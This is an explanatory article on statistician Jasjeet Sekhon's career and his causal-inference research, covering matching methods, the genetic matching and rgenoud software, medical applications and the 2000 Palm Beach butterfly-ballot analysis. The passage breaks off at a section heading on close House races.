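# Jasjeet Sekhon's career before Google DeepMind

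## Sekhon's posts from 1993 to 2026 and the problem his research addresses

Jasjeet Sekhon is a statistician and political scientist who works on causal inference, the use of statistics to distinguish what an action caused from what merely coincided with it. He has published on hip replacements and close House races. He taught at Harvard, Berkeley and Yale, and from 2018 he also worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. On 18 March 2026, Google's AI unit DeepMind hired him as chief strategy officer, Anirban Sen reported for Reuters. CRN's *Google DeepMind Hires New AI Chief Strategy Leader* (2026) quoted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who wanted a partner on strategy across "research, commercialization, policy and more". Eight months later, on 16 November, Sekhon announced that he had left for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, according to Jiemian News'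 *谷歌DeepMind首席战略官加入Anthropic* (2026).

### Degrees and posts

Most of the dates below come from Sekhon's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023).

| Dates | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | BA (Honours) | University of British Columbia |
| 1999 | PhD in government (adviser: Walter Mebane) | Cornell |
| Jan 1999 – Dec 2003 | Assistant professor of government | Harvard |
| Jan 2004 – July 2005 | Associate professor of government | Harvard |
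| July 2005 – July 2012 | Associate professor of political science, and of statistics too from Sept 2011 | Berkeley |
| July 2012 – June 2014 | Professor of political science and statistics | Berkeley |
| July 2014 – June 2021 | Robson Professor of Political Science and Statistics | Berkeley |
| July 2020 – about 2025 | Eugene Meyer Professor, in statistics and data science and in political science | Yale |
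| 2018 – 2026 | Machine learning and AI posts | Bridgewater Associates |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would overstate his years of experience. He held chairs at both Berkeley and Yale from July 2020 to June 2021, and he was also a professor for most of his time at Bridgewater.

Two of the dates are slightly uncertain. Sekhon's CV lists his Bridgewater work from 2019, but Reuters and Bridgewater's own profile, *Jasjeet Sekhon*, give 2018 as the year he joined. The CV may start from a later job title. It dates from December 2023 and gives no end date for his Yale post. CRN described him in March 2026 as a former Yale professor who had spent five years there, which puts his departure at around 2025.

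He came to statistics from political science. His doctorate is from a government department, and he had been teaching for more than twelve years before a statistics department appointed him. At Berkeley he also held roles outside the two departments. EGAP, a research network, lists him in its member profile *Jasjeet Sekhon* as chief scientist of an institute for engineering leadership and director of a centre for causal inference and program evaluation.

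### Potential outcomes

In *The Neyman-Rubin Model of Causal Inference and Estimation via Matching Methods*, Sekhon (2007) uses a voter called Jane to explain the basic problem. If a campaign worker visits Jane at home and she then votes, the question is whether she would have voted without the visit.

Jane has two potential outcomes. Write Y(1) for what she does if she gets the visit and Y(0) for what she does if she doesn't, with 1 for voting and 0 for staying at home. The treatment effect for Jane is the difference:

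τ = Y(1) − Y(0)

If she would have voted anyway, both numbers are 1 and the visit did nothing. If the visit got her to the polls, the effect is 1. The trouble is that the world only ever shows one of the two. With T = 1 for a visit and T = 0 for no visit, the outcome anyone can record is

Y = T × Y(1) + (1 − T) × Y(0)

and the other potential outcome drops out. This is why Sekhon calls causal inference a missing-data problem. Interviewing Jane at length doesn't get around it and neither does a bigger computer. What researchers can hope to learn is an average effect over many people.

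Sekhon's review *Opiates for the Matches* (2009) traces the notation to a 1923 article in Polish by Jerzy Neyman, who did not propose there that treatments be physically assigned at random. R. A. Fisher introduced that idea in the 1920s and 1930s, and Donald Rubin extended the framework to studies without random assignment in 1974.

As Fisher pointed out, random assignment makes averages usable. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets a visit. The toss is unrelated to age, past turnout or any other covariate (a characteristic measured before treatment), and to things nobody measured, such as how much Jane likes the candidate. In a large enough sample, the two groups are therefore alike in all these respects. Statisticians call this covariate balance when they check it on the measured characteristics. The average treatment effect is then the average outcome in the visited group minus the average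 in the other group.

Sekhon writes at length about how experiments can still go wrong. In one of his examples, a California welfare experiment cut the benefits of teenage girls who failed to get passing grades. Some girls in the control group thought the rule applied to them too, probably because they knew girls in the treatment group, so the comparison probably understated the rule's effect. Random assignment does not prevent this kind of spillover.

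Refusals are easier to handle. Suppose a campaign picks homes to visit at random, and only 40% of the people it picked open the door. Turnout among everyone it picked is 2 points higher than among the rest. If an unanswered knock changes nothing and nobody in the control group got a visit, the whole 2 points must come from the 40% who answered, so the effect on them is 2 ÷ 0.4, or 5 points.

### A helpful drug that looks harmful

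Treatments are often not assigned at random. In an observational study, someone other than the researcher decides who gets the treatment, usually for a reason. In a made-up example, doctors have a drug and 200 patients, half severely ill and half mildly ill, and they give the drug mostly to the severe cases.

| Patients | With the drug | Deaths | Without the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
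| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

Severe patients die less often with the drug (40% against 50%), and so do mild patients (5% against 10%). Yet the bottom row alone would suggest that the drug kills people, since 33% of those who took it died, against 18% of those who didn't. The overall death rate is higher with the drug because most of the people who took it were already likelier to die. This distortion is called confounding, and it arises when people who receive a treatment already differ from those who don't.

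If severity is the only difference between the two groups, the distortion is exactly 24 percentage points. Without the drug, the 100 people who took it would have died at a rate of 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. The people who did not take it died at a rate of 18%, which is 24 points lower. In fact 33% of the drug group died, so the drug saved 9 in every 100 of them. Subtracting those 9 points from the 24-point difference gives the misleading 15-point gap.

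The 9 points are the average effect on the treated. The average effect over all 200 patients, half severe and half mild, is smaller, (10 + 5) ÷ 2 = 7.5 points, because the drug does less for mild cases and most mild patients didn't get it. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors helped the patients they treated last year would use the 9, while a health ministry considering giving the drug to everybody would use the 7.5.

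The solution here was to compare severe patients with severe patients and mild patients with mild patients. *Matching methods for causal inference* (2010), a review of the field, describes a similar general aim, which is to come as close as possible to a randomised experiment by obtaining treated and control groups with similar covariates.

The repair needs two assumptions, though. The first is overlap, which means that every kind of patient had some chance of getting the drug and some chance of not getting it. If all 100 severe patients had taken it, there would be nobody to compare them with. The second is that within each severity group, the choice of who got the drug was as good as random. If doctors gave it to the sickest of the severe patients, even the 40% against 50% comparison would be biased, and nobody could tell from the table.

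Sekhon calls this last assumption "a large concession". More data doesn't make it any safer, since data on two million patients sorted by the same doctors would give the same wrong answer, only more precisely. He advises researchers to start with a question the statistician Harold Dorn posed in 1953: how would they run the study if a controlled experiment were possible? Sekhon argues that a researcher who can't answer it doesn't really know what the study is estimating. He also thinks no amount of modelling makes the step from correlation to causation persuasive without a strong design, such as an experiment or a sharp cut-off that splits similar people into two groups.

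### When every confounder is on file

In *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021), Sekhon and four co-authors, including Aronow and Robins, argue that an observational study is not as good as a randomized trial, even when the researcher has measured everything that matters.

Their argument turns on the propensity score, which is a person's chance of getting the treatment given their covariates. In the drug example it is 0.8 for severe patients and 0.2 for mild ones. Anyone who knows these scores can undo the doctors' sorting by dividing each death by the chance that the patient ended up in that group:

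- with the drug: (32 ÷ 0.8 + 1 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 200 = 22.5%
- without the drug: (10 ÷ 0.2 + 8 ÷ 0.8) ÷ 200 = 30%

The difference is the same 7.5 points. This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, from 1952, and it is unbiased no matter how the scores vary from patient to patient. Researchers know the scores in a trial because they set them, but in an observational study they have to estimate them from the data.

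That is easy with two kinds of patient. But if "severe or mild" is replaced with an exact blood reading, no two patients share a value, so there is no group in which to count how many got the drug. Building on a 1997 theorem by James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov, the five authors show that without further assumptions, no method can then guarantee an accurate answer across all the populations the data might have come from, even in a huge sample. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that patients with similar readings have similar chances of treatment and of death. This is often sensible, but the data cannot confirm it. When the scores are known, the assumption is unnecessary, and the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

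Aronow and colleagues also simulated a treatment that does nothing, repeating each set-up 500 times. In the hardest one, the chance of treatment and the chance of the outcome both jump between 0.1 and 0.9 across a very large number of tiny intervals. Methods that used the true scores had clearly smaller errors. They designed that case to be difficult, and it seems unlikely that many doctors prescribe with such abrupt changes. Recommendation algorithms might, however, and they urge companies that run these algorithms to record the probabilities used to assign people to treatments.

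The paper opens with a passage from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote that once we understand why randomised trials work, there is no need to put them on a pedestal. The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Pearl is right about what one could work out from data on an entire population. But researchers only ever have finite samples, and for those Sekhon and his co-authors have the stronger argument.

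### Small patterns in noisy data

Even without confounding, chance can hide a real effect. If a coin toss had decided who got the drug, with 100 patients in each group, the typical chance error would be about 6 points. The true effect is 7.5 points, so the trial would quite often fail to detect it. With ten times as many patients, the error would fall to about 2 points.

The problem is far worse in financial markets, where researchers cannot collect ten times as much historical data. The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, which *LambdaRankIC* (2026), a paper on ranking stocks, defines as the variance of the predictable part of a return divided by the variance of the random part. For monthly stock returns, models typically explain less than 1% of the variation in data they were not fitted to. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) gives a higher ceiling of about 5% for return prediction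 in general, and adds that the relationship between returns and their predictors tends to change over time.

The 1% figure corresponds to a correlation of 0.1 between forecast and outcome. It takes about 400 months of data, or 33 years, for a correlation that weak to be two standard errors above zero, and the pattern may well have disappeared by then.

*Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025), however, argues that the true predictability is often many times higher than the raw estimates, because a model with too little data can't find a pattern that is really there. If that is correct, better methods have more to gain than the 1% suggests, though an investor with the same short history still has to find the pattern. Bridgewater describes Sekhon's focus as estimating causal relationships in settings with weak signals and limited data.

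### Standing in the field

Other methodologists rate him highly. The American Statistical Association made him a Fellow in 2021, an honour that goes to a third of 1 percent of its members each year, according to the University of Georgia. The Society for Political Methodology's *The Society* page lists him among its 2019 Fellows. That title is for people whose methods have had a major international impact on later scholarship, according to the Institute for Social Research's *John Jackson and Walter Mebane named members of first class of Fellows*. Mebane, one of those first Fellows, was Sekhon's doctoral adviser.

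The first prize on his CV is Cornell's 1999 award for the best government dissertation. In 2005 he won the Gosnell Prize, given for the best methodological work at any political science conference in the preceding year. His winning paper was on genetic matching, a way of finding comparable people in observational data. He also won the Robert H. Durr Award in 2004 and 2009, for papers applying quantitative methods to a substantive problem, the Warren Miller Prize in 2012 and 2019, and a software award in 2012. These awards are for research, so they are relevant to only one of the three parts of the job Hassabis described.

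Sekhon was also a founding co-editor of the *Journal of Causal Inference*, with Maya Petersen, Mark van der Laan and Pearl, with whom he disagreed in print ten years later. Pearl announced the journal on the Causality Blog (2011), complaining that existing journals obscured causal questions with the language of ordinary regression. He wanted a journal where different disciplines could develop a shared language. The economics blogger econjeff (2011), in *New journal on causality*, liked the idea but regretted that none of the editors was an economist.

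Pearl had planned the first issue of the Journal of Causal Inference for that autumn, but the publisher dates the first publication to June 2013. Sekhon was still one of five editors-in-chief on the journal's 2015 masthead. By January 2026, the other four had moved to the advisory board, and his name no longer appeared on the journal's web page.

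## Genetic matching: comparing like with like in medical and social data, 1997 to 2016

In 1997, while Sekhon was a doctoral student at Cornell, he and his adviser, Walter Mebane, wrote GENOUD, a program that searches for the highest or lowest point of a mathematical function. They published the theory behind it in 1998. Genetic matching, the method that won Sekhon the Gosnell Prize in 2005, runs on GENOUD's successor.

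### A search program for functions with many peaks

Statisticians often fit a model by searching for the parameter values that score best on a chosen function. The usual method starts from one set of values, calculates the function's slope (the derivative), and moves in the direction that improves the score until the slope is zero. This is quick if the function has one smooth peak. If it has several, the search stops at the top of whichever one it started on, and the output doesn't show that there is a higher one.

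An evolutionary search starts with a large population of guesses scattered over the whole range. The program scores them all and produces a new generation, mostly from the better ones, by copying some guesses, altering others at random and combining others. After many generations, the population gathers on the good hills. Random changes are a slow way to climb the last few steps, though, because they don't use the slope, which gives the uphill direction immediately.

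*Genetic Optimization Using Derivatives* (Mebane and Sekhon, 2011) describes rgenoud, a version for the statistical language R that combines evolutionary search with slope-following. It has nine rules for making new guesses. Eight are evolutionary, and the ninth runs BFGS, a slope-following method, from an existing guess for a set number of steps. By default, the program also runs BFGS on the best guess in each generation. Mebane and Sekhon warn that following slopes too early or too often can keep the search from reaching the highest peak.

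Their first example is a curve with five peaks. With 3,000 guesses, rgenoud found the highest peak after a single generation, and the whole run took three seconds. This is a modest result, because the curve has only one parameter and one of the random starting guesses was already within 0.003 of the top.

The harder tests were 22 standard functions, 12 of them with 30 parameters each. On one function with a minimum of −10, an earlier evolutionary program averaged −5.5 over 50 runs, and rgenoud averaged about −10 with its larger settings. The settings matter a lot. On a function shaped like a staircase, where slopes don't help locate the minimum, runs with 5,000 guesses and 30 generations ended 18.6 above the minimum on average, while runs with 10,000 guesses and 100 generations reached it every time. The older program still did better on one of the 22 functions.

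Awkward functions like these come up in real statistical work. Mebane and Sekhon simulated 1,000 observations, 100 of which came from a different process than the rest. Ordinary regression estimated the two main coefficients as 0.68 and −0.72, although the true values for the other 900 were 1 and −1. Some estimators largely ignore the 100 unusual observations, but the functions they minimise have many points where the slope is undefined. By 2011, more than twelve other R packages relied on rgenoud, and Sekhon received a software award for it in 2012.

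### What was wrong with the older ways of matching

The drug example had only two kinds of patient to match. Ten yes-or-no covariates make 1,024 kinds of people, and adding age and past earnings leaves hardly anyone with an exact match. Researchers therefore need a measure of how similar two people are.

One common choice is Mahalanobis distance:

MD(Xi, Xj) = √( (Xi − Xj)ᵀ S⁻¹ (Xi − Xj) )

Xi and Xj are the lists of covariates for two people, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each covariate varies and how the covariates vary together. In effect, the formula measures each gap in standard deviations and avoids counting the same difference twice when two covariates are correlated. It works well for covariates with roughly bell-shaped distributions but poorly for earnings, because many people in a job programme earned nothing the year before and a few earned a lot.

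The other common choice is to match people on the propensity score, their chance of receiving the treatment. Two people with the same score can be different, but in a large sample the differences even out between the groups, as long as the score is right. Researchers rarely know the right formula for the score.

In *Opiates for the Matches*, Sekhon complains that in practice both methods often make the groups less alike on measured covariates than they were before. He also explains why treating all covariates equally can be a mistake. If the outcome depends on the fourth power of one covariate but only on the plain value of another, a small leftover difference in the first will usually bias the estimate far more than the same difference in the second.

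Statisticians had long recommended checking covariate balance after matching, revising the propensity formula and checking again. According to Sekhon, researchers stop when they are satisfied "or when they tire", but many seem not to have checked balance at all. In *Genetic Matching for Estimating Causal Effects* (2012), Diamond and Sekhon looked at 23 applications of matching that one economics journal had published since 2000. Eleven reported some measure of balance, and only one reported it for every variable used in the matching.

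### The weighted distance and the loop

Diamond and Sekhon handed this chore to a computer. They added a set of weights, W, to the Mahalanobis formula:

GMD(Xi, Xj, W) = √( (Xi − Xj)ᵀ (S^(−1/2))ᵀ W S^(−1/2) (Xi − Xj) )

W is a square grid of numbers with zeros everywhere except on the diagonal, so it amounts to one weight per covariate. S^(−1/2) puts the covariates on a common scale. If they are uncorrelated, the formula becomes

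distance = √( w₁ × (gap₁ ÷ s₁)² + w₂ × (gap₂ ÷ s₂)² + … )

where s₁ is the standard deviation of the first covariate, w₁ is its weight, and so on.

In a made-up example, a trainee aged 30 earned $2,000 last year. The standard deviations are 10 years for age and $5,000 for earnings. Candidate A is 35 and also earned $2,000, while candidate B is 31 and earned $6,000. With equal weights, A is at a distance of 0.5 and B at about 0.81, so A is the match. If age gets a weight of 4, A's distance rises to 1.0 and B's to about 0.82, so B becomes the match.

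The list of covariates can include the propensity score itself. Putting all the weight on the score gives ordinary propensity score matching. Putting none on it and equal weights on everything else gives Mahalanobis matching. The best weights usually lie somewhere else, and the program looks for them in a loop:

1. Propose a batch of weight sets, for example 1,000 of them.
2. With each set, match every treated person to the nearest untreated person. The same untreated person can serve more than once.
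3. In each matched sample, run two tests on every covariate. A paired t-test compares the averages, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test looks for the largest gap between the two full distributions. Low p-values indicate that the groups differ.
4. Score each weight set by its lowest p-value, which belongs to the worst-balanced covariate.
5. Make a new batch from the weight sets with the best scores, and repeat until the scores stop improving.

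The search doesn't use the outcome, so a researcher can run it for as long as they like without steering the result towards the answer they want. It uses rgenoud with derivatives switched off because there is no useful slope to follow. A tiny change in the weights either leaves every match unchanged or swaps one person for another.

The researcher still has to choose the covariates and the measure of balance. Diamond and Sekhon use p-values only as a common scale for comparing different tests, and they admit that nobody knows the best way to measure balance.

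The loop takes a lot of computing, since 20 generations of 1,000 weight sets mean matching the whole sample 20,000 times. Sekhon's R package for it, Matching, has been available since 2004. *Multivariate and Propensity Score Matching Software with Automated Balance Optimization* (Sekhon, 2011) describes how the package spreads the search over several processors. Sekhon still maintained it when a new version came out in October 2024, and RDocumentation's *Multivariate and Propensity Score Matching with Automated Balance Search* (2024) lists 7,789 downloads a month.

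### Tests on simulated data

Diamond and Sekhon first used a simulation designed by other researchers, with ten covariates and a true treatment effect of −0.4. Its seven scenarios differ in the formula for the chance of treatment, which ranges from a simple additive one to one with many squares and interactions. They ran each scenario 1,000 times with 1,000 people and again with 5,000. They compared genetic matching with propensity scores estimated by logistic regression, the standard method, and by random forests and boosted trees, two machine-learning methods that combine many decision trees.

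Genetic matching had the smallest typical error in all 14 set-ups and the smallest bias in 11. In the most complicated scenario with 1,000 people, its average estimate was 2.4% away from the truth, compared with 4.8% for random forests, 14.5% for boosted trees and 16.8% for logistic regression.

They designed the second simulation themselves and meant it to be difficult, so they made the usual propensity formula badly wrong. They took covariates from a real job-training study, with 185 treated people and 260 controls, and made up earnings that the training raised by exactly $1,000.

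| Method | Bias (% of the true effect) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 48.5 | $1,611 |
| Genetic matching | 4.3 | $512 |
| Logistic regression | 51.2 | $1,832 |
| Random forests | 81.3 | $2,223 |
| Boosted trees | 103.9 | $2,492 |

Three of the four matching methods did worse than no adjustment, which is a good reason to check balance. Genetic matching did far better, but a typical error of $512 is still large when the true effect is $1,000. Both simulations also left out unmeasured factors that influence both treatment and outcome, the hardest problem in real observational studies.

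### The job-training benchmark

Real datasets with a known treatment effect are rare. In the mid-1970s an American programme called National Supported Work gave disadvantaged people 6 to 18 months of work experience. Its organisers chose the participants at random, so comparing their 1978 earnings with those of the control group gives a fair estimate of the programme's effect. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), to test whether any observational method could reproduce the experimental result.

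Economists have argued ever since about which participants belong in the test, so the benchmark has three versions. The numbers in brackets are the lowest p-values after matching, and higher values mean better balance.

| Participants | Experiment | Genetic matching, CPS | Genetic matching, PSID |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaLonde's men (297 treated) | $886 | $281 (0.23) | −$571 (0.024) |
| Dehejia and Wahba's subset (185 treated) | $1,794 | $1,734 (0.21) | $1,045 (0.029) |
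| Smith and Todd's subset (108 treated) | $2,748 | $1,631 (0.46) | $1,331 (0.089) |

The $1,734 is very close to the benchmark. For the same participants, propensity models that used smaller groups from the same surveys and balanced the averages gave estimates between −$1,044 and $705. In *Opiates for the Matches*, Sekhon had written that genetic matching was able "to reliably recover the experimental benchmark". The later figures support this for only one of the six combinations. The best balance in the table, 0.46, came with an estimate more than $1,100 too low. All six 95% confidence intervals include zero, so no single estimate would have shown that the programme worked.

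LaLonde's full sample lacks earnings for 1974. People often enter job training after an unusually bad year, and they can't be told apart from people who always earn little using only one year of earnings. Diamond and Sekhon expected the bias to be worst in this sample. Smith and Todd had pointed to other gaps in the data. The programme took in ex-addicts and ex-convicts, and eight covariates seem unlikely to be enough to find similar people in a national survey.

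Another exercise, with a million random sets of weights, helps explain why economists had disagreed for so long. In Dehejia and Wahba's subset, badly balanced matches gave estimates both above and below the benchmark, so one team could get the right answer by luck while another team with an equally mediocre propensity model got the wrong one.

### Weighting instead of matching

At about the same time, other researchers were using weights to balance the groups. Jens Hainmueller's entropy balancing, from 2012, weights each untreated person so that the untreated group's weighted averages equal those of the treated group. It needs no genetic search and makes the chosen averages agree exactly where that is possible, while genetic matching can only get as close as the available people allow. But the researcher has to choose which features of the distributions to equalise, and the distributions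 can still differ in other ways. The KS test in genetic matching, by contrast, compares the whole distribution of each covariate.

Diamond and Sekhon mentioned another weighting method, auxiliary-to-study tilting. It is doubly robust, meaning that it gives the right answer in large samples if either the model of who gets treated or the model of the outcome is correct. They were less sure how such methods behave in small samples when some people were almost certain to get the treatment or almost certain not to. If treated people are weighted by the inverse of their chance of treatment, someone who had a 2% chance counts as 50 people, and a few such people can determine the result.

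They did not compare these methods with their own, so the paper gives no reason to prefer matching in general. Weighting relies on the same assumption that nothing important is missing from the data.

### Severe flu and the heart-lung machine

Much of Sekhon's applied work with genetic matching was in health, often with Richard Grieve of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM). An early success involved pulmonary artery catheters, tubes that doctors thread into the artery between the heart and lungs to monitor very ill patients. Sekhon reports that genetic matching on observational data led to the same substantive conclusion as a randomised trial, whereas earlier observational work had not.

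During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, some patients' lungs failed so badly that doctors turned to extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. Its value was controversial. In *Referral to an Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation Center* (2011), Noah, Peek, Sekhon and colleagues followed all 80 patients whom the UK's four adult ECMO centres accepted and received that winter. They matched these patients in three ways with comparable patients from a pool of 1,756.

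| Matching method | Pairs | Deaths among referred patients | Deaths among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual matching | 59 | 14 (23.7%) | 31 (52.5%) |
| Propensity score | 75 | 18 (24.0%) | 35 (46.7%) |
| Genetic matching | 75 | 18 (24.0%) | 38 (50.7%) |

By every method, referred patients were about half as likely to die in hospital. The analysis included all transferred patients, even the 11 who never received ECMO, so it measures the effect of referral to a specialist centre, not of ECMO alone.

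Genetic matching made little difference here, since its comparison group and that of propensity score matching differed by three deaths. The patients without a match matter more. Of the 80 referred patients, 22 died, but only 18 of the 75 in the propensity and genetic matches did, so four of the five left out must have died. With those five included, the death rate among referred patients was 27.5%, still far below that of the comparison groups.

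A bigger worry is that patients entered the referred group only if they lived long enough to be moved and a specialist centre accepted them. If doctors held back patients who looked too unstable to travel or too ill to save, for reasons missing from the records, the referred group would have done better even if the centres had no advantage. Noah and colleagues used detailed data on physiology and other illnesses, which reduces the problem but can't rule it out. The gap is so large that only a strong hidden difference between the groups could explain all of it.

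### Effects that cannot exist

The main objection to genetic matching is that balance on measured covariates does not show whether unmeasured ones are balanced. Sekhon makes this point himself in *Opiates for the Matches*, where he introduces the technical part of the article by saying that the assumption of no hidden differences matters far more than the choice of matching method.

His evidence comes from a dispute about a 1998 experiment in New Haven, in which Alan Gerber and Donald Green found that short, non-partisan phone calls urging people to vote did not raise turnout. Kosuke Imai, who thought the random assignment had gone wrong, reanalysed the data in 2005 with propensity score matching and concluded that the calls had worked. It later turned out that Gerber and Green had randomised households rather than individuals, and that the groups were balanced at the household level.

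Sekhon describes two placebo tests, which apply a method to a case where the true effect has to be zero. The first used people whom the campaign had meant to call but never reached. A call that nobody received can't change turnout, yet matching of the kind Imai used gave an estimated effect of −5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.3. The second used later experiments in Michigan and Iowa to estimate the effect of the calls on turnout in an election held before they were made. The estimate was +1.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.26.

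The second test is especially damaging because it matched people exactly on age, gender, household size, earlier turnout and how competitive the election was. Those covariates were perfectly balanced, so a better search for matches would not have helped. Presumably people who answer the phone are also more likely to vote, for reasons that voter files don't record.

Sekhon concludes that the assumption "should be considered incorrect unless compelling evidence to the contrary is provided". He wants researchers to run placebo tests whenever they can and readers to mark down studies without them. He writes that the stakes can be very high, and that tens of thousands of women probably died because doctors prescribed hormone replacement therapy based on observational studies.

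Genetic matching is still useful. The job-training simulation showed how much a bad adjustment can distort an estimate even when every confounder has been measured, and genetic matching handles that part of the problem well. But a study with excellent balance on the measured variables can still be wrong if it is missing a confounder.

### The Cancer Drugs Fund

In 2016, Sekhon applied this argument to a dispute over health policy. England had set up the Cancer Drugs Fund in 2010 to pay for expensive new drugs outside the usual approval process. Its budget grew from £50 million to £340 million a year. The fund was supposed to collect data on how patients fared, but 93% of the outcome data for 2014–15 were incomplete, according to LSHTM's *England's Cancer Drugs Fund 'failed to deliver meaningful value to patients and society'*. A reformed fund opened in July 2016. It allowed NICE, which assesses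 whether treatments are worth their cost to the National Health Service, to approve a promising drug for about two years while the health service gathered "real world" data on it.

Grieve, Abrams and colleagues (2016), in *Cancer Drugs Fund requires further reform*, objected to this plan in the BMJ. Sekhon was one of the twelve authors, along with the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the doctor and writer Ben Goldacre. They argued that patients who get a new drug differ from those who don't in ways that the records miss, so the comparison would be biased. They added that the NHS finds it very hard to withdraw a drug once it has started paying for it. It had gone on funding beta interferon for multiple sclerosis after an independent evaluation found no benefit. (That evaluation also used real-world data, which makes it a slightly awkward example.)

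Grieve and colleagues proposed that patients should get such drugs only in cheap, simple randomised trials. Doctors would enrol patients during ordinary care, patients would be randomly assigned to the new drug or the current treatment, and researchers would follow the results through existing NHS records. Grieve and colleagues accepted careful observational studies where a trial would be unethical or impractical.

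Hatswell (2016), replying in *New Cancer Drugs Fund solves the wrong problem*, supported moving the money to trials, but mainly because observational data would seldom settle the long-term questions, such as survival, that approval depends on. Longson and colleagues (2016), replying for NICE in *Cancer Drugs Fund*, said that the fund did not exist only to support observational data collection.

NICE had a point, since Macdonald and Goldacre found that observational data were the main source of evidence in only six of the 19 data-collection agreements in place by August 2018 (*Does The Reformed Cancer Drug Fund Generate Evidence On Effectiveness?*). But all 19 planned to use such data, and the researchers could not find a study protocol for any of them. Officials told them that the health service would write the methods after collecting the data, which makes it easier to pick an analysis that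 gives a convenient answer. When NICE reassessed one of the drugs, pembrolizumab for lung cancer, in 2018, its report did not mention the planned patient data.

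## Election research: the Florida ballot of 2000 and the test of close House races

Studying elections poses much the same problem as studying new cancer drugs. Nobody assigns ballot papers, district boundaries or victories at random, so researchers have to look for fair comparisons in the available election records. Sekhon did this from his first years at Harvard, starting with about 3,000 unusual votes in Florida.

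### The butterfly ballot

On 7 November 2000, voters in Palm Beach County, Florida, voted for president on an unusual punch card that listed the candidates in two columns, with a single column of holes between them. George W. Bush was first on the left and had the first hole. Al Gore was second on the left but had the third hole, because the second belonged to Pat Buchanan of the Reform Party, who was first on the right. A Gore supporter who read only the left-hand column could easily punch the hole for Buchanan. The county's elections supervisor had reportedly split the names over two pages to make the type larger.

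Buchanan received 3,411 votes in this heavily Democratic county, where his campaign had never bought an advertisement. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, which gave him the presidency. Sekhon, Mebane and three colleagues posted an analysis online four days after the election and later served with Henry Brady of Berkeley as unpaid expert witnesses in one of the lawsuits. No court heard evidence on the ballot's effect, because Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the ballot was not illegal.

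In *The Butterfly Did It*, Wand, Shotts and four colleagues (2001) had to show that the ballot caused the extra votes and that most of them would otherwise have gone to Gore. They first asked how surprising Buchanan's total was. Percentages alone are a poor guide. If Buchanan is expected to get 1% everywhere, getting three votes instead of one in a county of 100 voters is an ordinary fluke, about 2 standard deviations above the expected result. In a county of 100,000 voters, getting 3,000 votes instead of 1,000 is the same percentage gap but 64 standard deviations above the expected result.

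Sekhon and his coauthors used the 1996 election results and census data to predict Buchanan's vote in 3,053 U.S. counties. They predicted 438 votes for Palm Beach. If only chance affected the count, the typical error would be √438, or about 21 votes. But counties also differ in ways the model misses, and votes in Florida's counties varied around the predictions about 3.8 times as much as they would by chance alone, which raises the typical error to about 80. Buchanan received 2,973 more votes in Palm Beach than predicted, about 37 times the typical error, or 36 times after a small correction for uncertainty in the prediction.

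Palm Beach's figure was the largest in the country. The second largest, 28, came from Jasper County, South Carolina, where one precinct had serious trouble with a voting machine and recorded 239 votes for Buchanan and one each for Bush and Gore. The ranking depends a little on the model. With past votes as the only predictors, Jasper comes first and Palm Beach second.

To stop counties like these from distorting the predictions, Wand and colleagues used a method that ignores any county whose result is more than four typical errors from its prediction. They fitted it using GENOUD, the search program from Sekhon's student days.

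Ross Perot, the Reform Party's candidate in 1996, had done slightly worse in Palm Beach than the same kind of model predicted, which suggests that local support for the party didn't explain Buchanan's unusually high vote. Absentee ballots gave a more direct test because they didn't use the butterfly layout. Buchanan got 0.85% of the election-day vote in Palm Beach and 0.22% of the absentee vote. The difference was 6.3 standard errors, and the next largest in any other Florida county was 1.65. The two groups of voters may well differ, since people choose whether to vote absentee and some are soldiers overseas, but that should have produced similar gaps in other counties, and it did not.

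Precinct results showed that Democratic voters had voted for Buchanan by mistake. Two other Reform candidates ran in parts of the county that year, for the State Senate and the US House. They did worse in precincts that favoured Bill Nelson, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, while Buchanan did better in those precincts. So the pattern was not simply due to Reform supporters living among Democrats, and a few faulty machines could hardly have produced it across the county.

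The last step used records of individual ballots, which show how the same person voted for president and for senator. Among Nelson's voters, 1.02% chose Buchanan on the butterfly ballot and 0.17% on the absentee ballot. The difference amounts to about 2,300 mistaken votes among Nelson's 269,835 election-day voters. Since 90% of Nelson's absentee voters chose Gore, at least 2,000 of the mistaken votes were probably meant for him.

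| Comparison | Estimated votes |
|---|---|
| Buchanan's total against the county prediction | 2,973 extra |
| Election-day voters at the absentee rate | 2,456 extra |
| Nelson's voters only, at the absentee rate | 2,294 extra |
| Of these, meant for Gore | at least 2,000 |
| Bush's certified margin in Florida | 537 |

Some Bush supporters may have made the same mistake. Even if all the other excess votes, on the highest estimate, were meant for Bush, Gore would still have had a net gain of about 1,000 votes, nearly twice the margin of victory. The conclusion is therefore hard to dispute, even though the exact number of mistakes is uncertain.

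A recount could not have recovered these votes, because the cards were clearly marked for Buchanan. The *Miami Herald* inspected disputed ballots across the state and found that the winner depended on the counting standard, with results ranging from a Gore win by 332 votes to a Bush win by 407. Wand and colleagues point out that Gore's losses from the butterfly ballot exceeded all of these margins.

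In 2003, Sekhon and Michael Herron, another of the six, wrote about Florida ballots on which people had voted for more than one presidential candidate. In 2006, Sekhon published two articles on the 2004 election in the magazine *Chance*. One was about the queues to vote in Franklin County, Ohio, and the other tried to explain why exit polls disagreed with the official results.

### Bare winners and bare losers

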